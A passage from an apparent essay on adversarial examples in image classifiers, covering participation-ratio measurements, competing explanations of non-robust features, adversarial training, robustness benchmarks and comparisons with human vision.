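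The sampling method makes this correlation less informative than it looks. Pure random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to the noise makes it classify the image as "cat", the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio stays near 3,072. A more robust network forces the search to make larger changes, which can concentrate the variance in fewer directions. The measured dimension therefore depends partly on how far the search has to move. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional classes, so the comparison doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. The steering experiments of Shao and colleagues also illustrate that such a correlation need not be causal.

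The human figure is also too low for a like-for-like comparison, because it covers only the photographs in a dataset, while the network's figure covers every image the network would accept. People accept far more than photographs. For example, a person would still say "cat" if a picture of a cat filled a quarter of an ImageNet-sized image and random pixels filled the rest. If the cat picture varies along 20 equal directions with ordinary contrast, the set of all such images has a participation ratio of about 500. This narrows the gap with a standard network's 130,000, but most of it remains. Standard networks, unlike people, confidently mistake pure noise for a cat.

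This confidence is evidence for the prior account, since the training photographs contain nothing like random noise and so don't determine its label. Classifier design also contributes to the confidence, because a standard network has to divide its probability among its classes, with no option for "none of these", though it could still spread the probability evenly.

Salvatore and colleagues argue from their results against the data account. If non-robust features were the only cause, they say, robust networks would ignore those features, but instead the whole set of images these networks assign to a class shrinks. Their sampling method gives this argument some support. A network that merely ignored a direction would leave the starting noise in that direction unchanged, so ignoring features would not by itself lower the ratio. But the ratio can also fall because the search makes large changes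 along the remaining features, which would happen if the network had stopped using the fragile ones.

### More data and larger networks

Robustness seems to need more capacity and more data, as Christiano guessed in 2018. *Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training generally needs larger networks. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that, for normally distributed classes, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of input values. ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 inputs, so this lower bound is 7 times as high.

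The strongest networks on the RobustBench leaderboard still use adversarial training, and many add images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. Among the CIFAR-10 networks whose samples Salvatore and colleagues display, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 rises from 43.21% for a 2020 network trained with a fast method to 60.04% for another 2020 network and 71.07% for one from 2023. These networks differ in architecture, data and training method, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from scale.

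Extra images could help under both the error account and the prior account, so progress through data does little to distinguish the two. Such progress is harder to explain under the pure data account, since extra images of the same kind contain the same non-robust features. However, adversarial training penalises the use of those features, and more images may help the network find robust ones to use instead.

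Fort, one of Salvatore's co-authors, had earlier designed a network to work more like human vision. It receives several copies of a photograph at once, at different resolutions and with random shifts and noise that imitate the eye's small movements. It also combines predictions from its intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves mostly dog-like features in the middle layers. Fort reported high robustness without adversarial training and with a small fraction of the usual computation. Such claims need caution because randomness and averaging can give an attacker misleading gradients, making a network look robust until someone designs an attack for it. In 2026 Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still described adversarial training as the dominant defence and wrote that nobody had found a strong universal defence.

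### What adversarial training changes

Dai suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. Strictly speaking, he is right that it need not change the prior, because it changes the training data. Gradient descent and the architecture stay the same, but many fragile functions no longer fit the data. One can also treat the attack as part of the learner, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they described adversarial training as enforcing a prior over features. The learner's data are then the original photographs, and it is biased toward different functions than ordinary training is.

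Adversarial training evidently changes how a network extrapolates well beyond the images it trained on. Gaziv and colleagues attacked a network trained at a budget of 3 with ten times that budget, and the perturbations moved people towards the intended class. Salvatore and colleagues ran a search from pure noise, far from any photograph, and it produced recognisable animals for a few classes. If training had only suppressed the features that an attack with a budget of 3 can exploit, the network's behaviour further away should have remained as unlike human vision as before.

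The change is incomplete, and it doesn't always bring a network closer to people. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions along which a class varies match those of real photographs only slightly better than chance, and most classes still include images that look like noise. Training at a budget of 10 did not make perturbations more effective on people than training at 3, so making a network resist larger L2 changes doesn't automatically make it more human. People don't judge similarity by Euclidean distance. As Borji points out, a slight rotation is hard to notice but changes many pixels by a large amount, while erasing a few important edges can alter what a picture shows with only a small L2 change.
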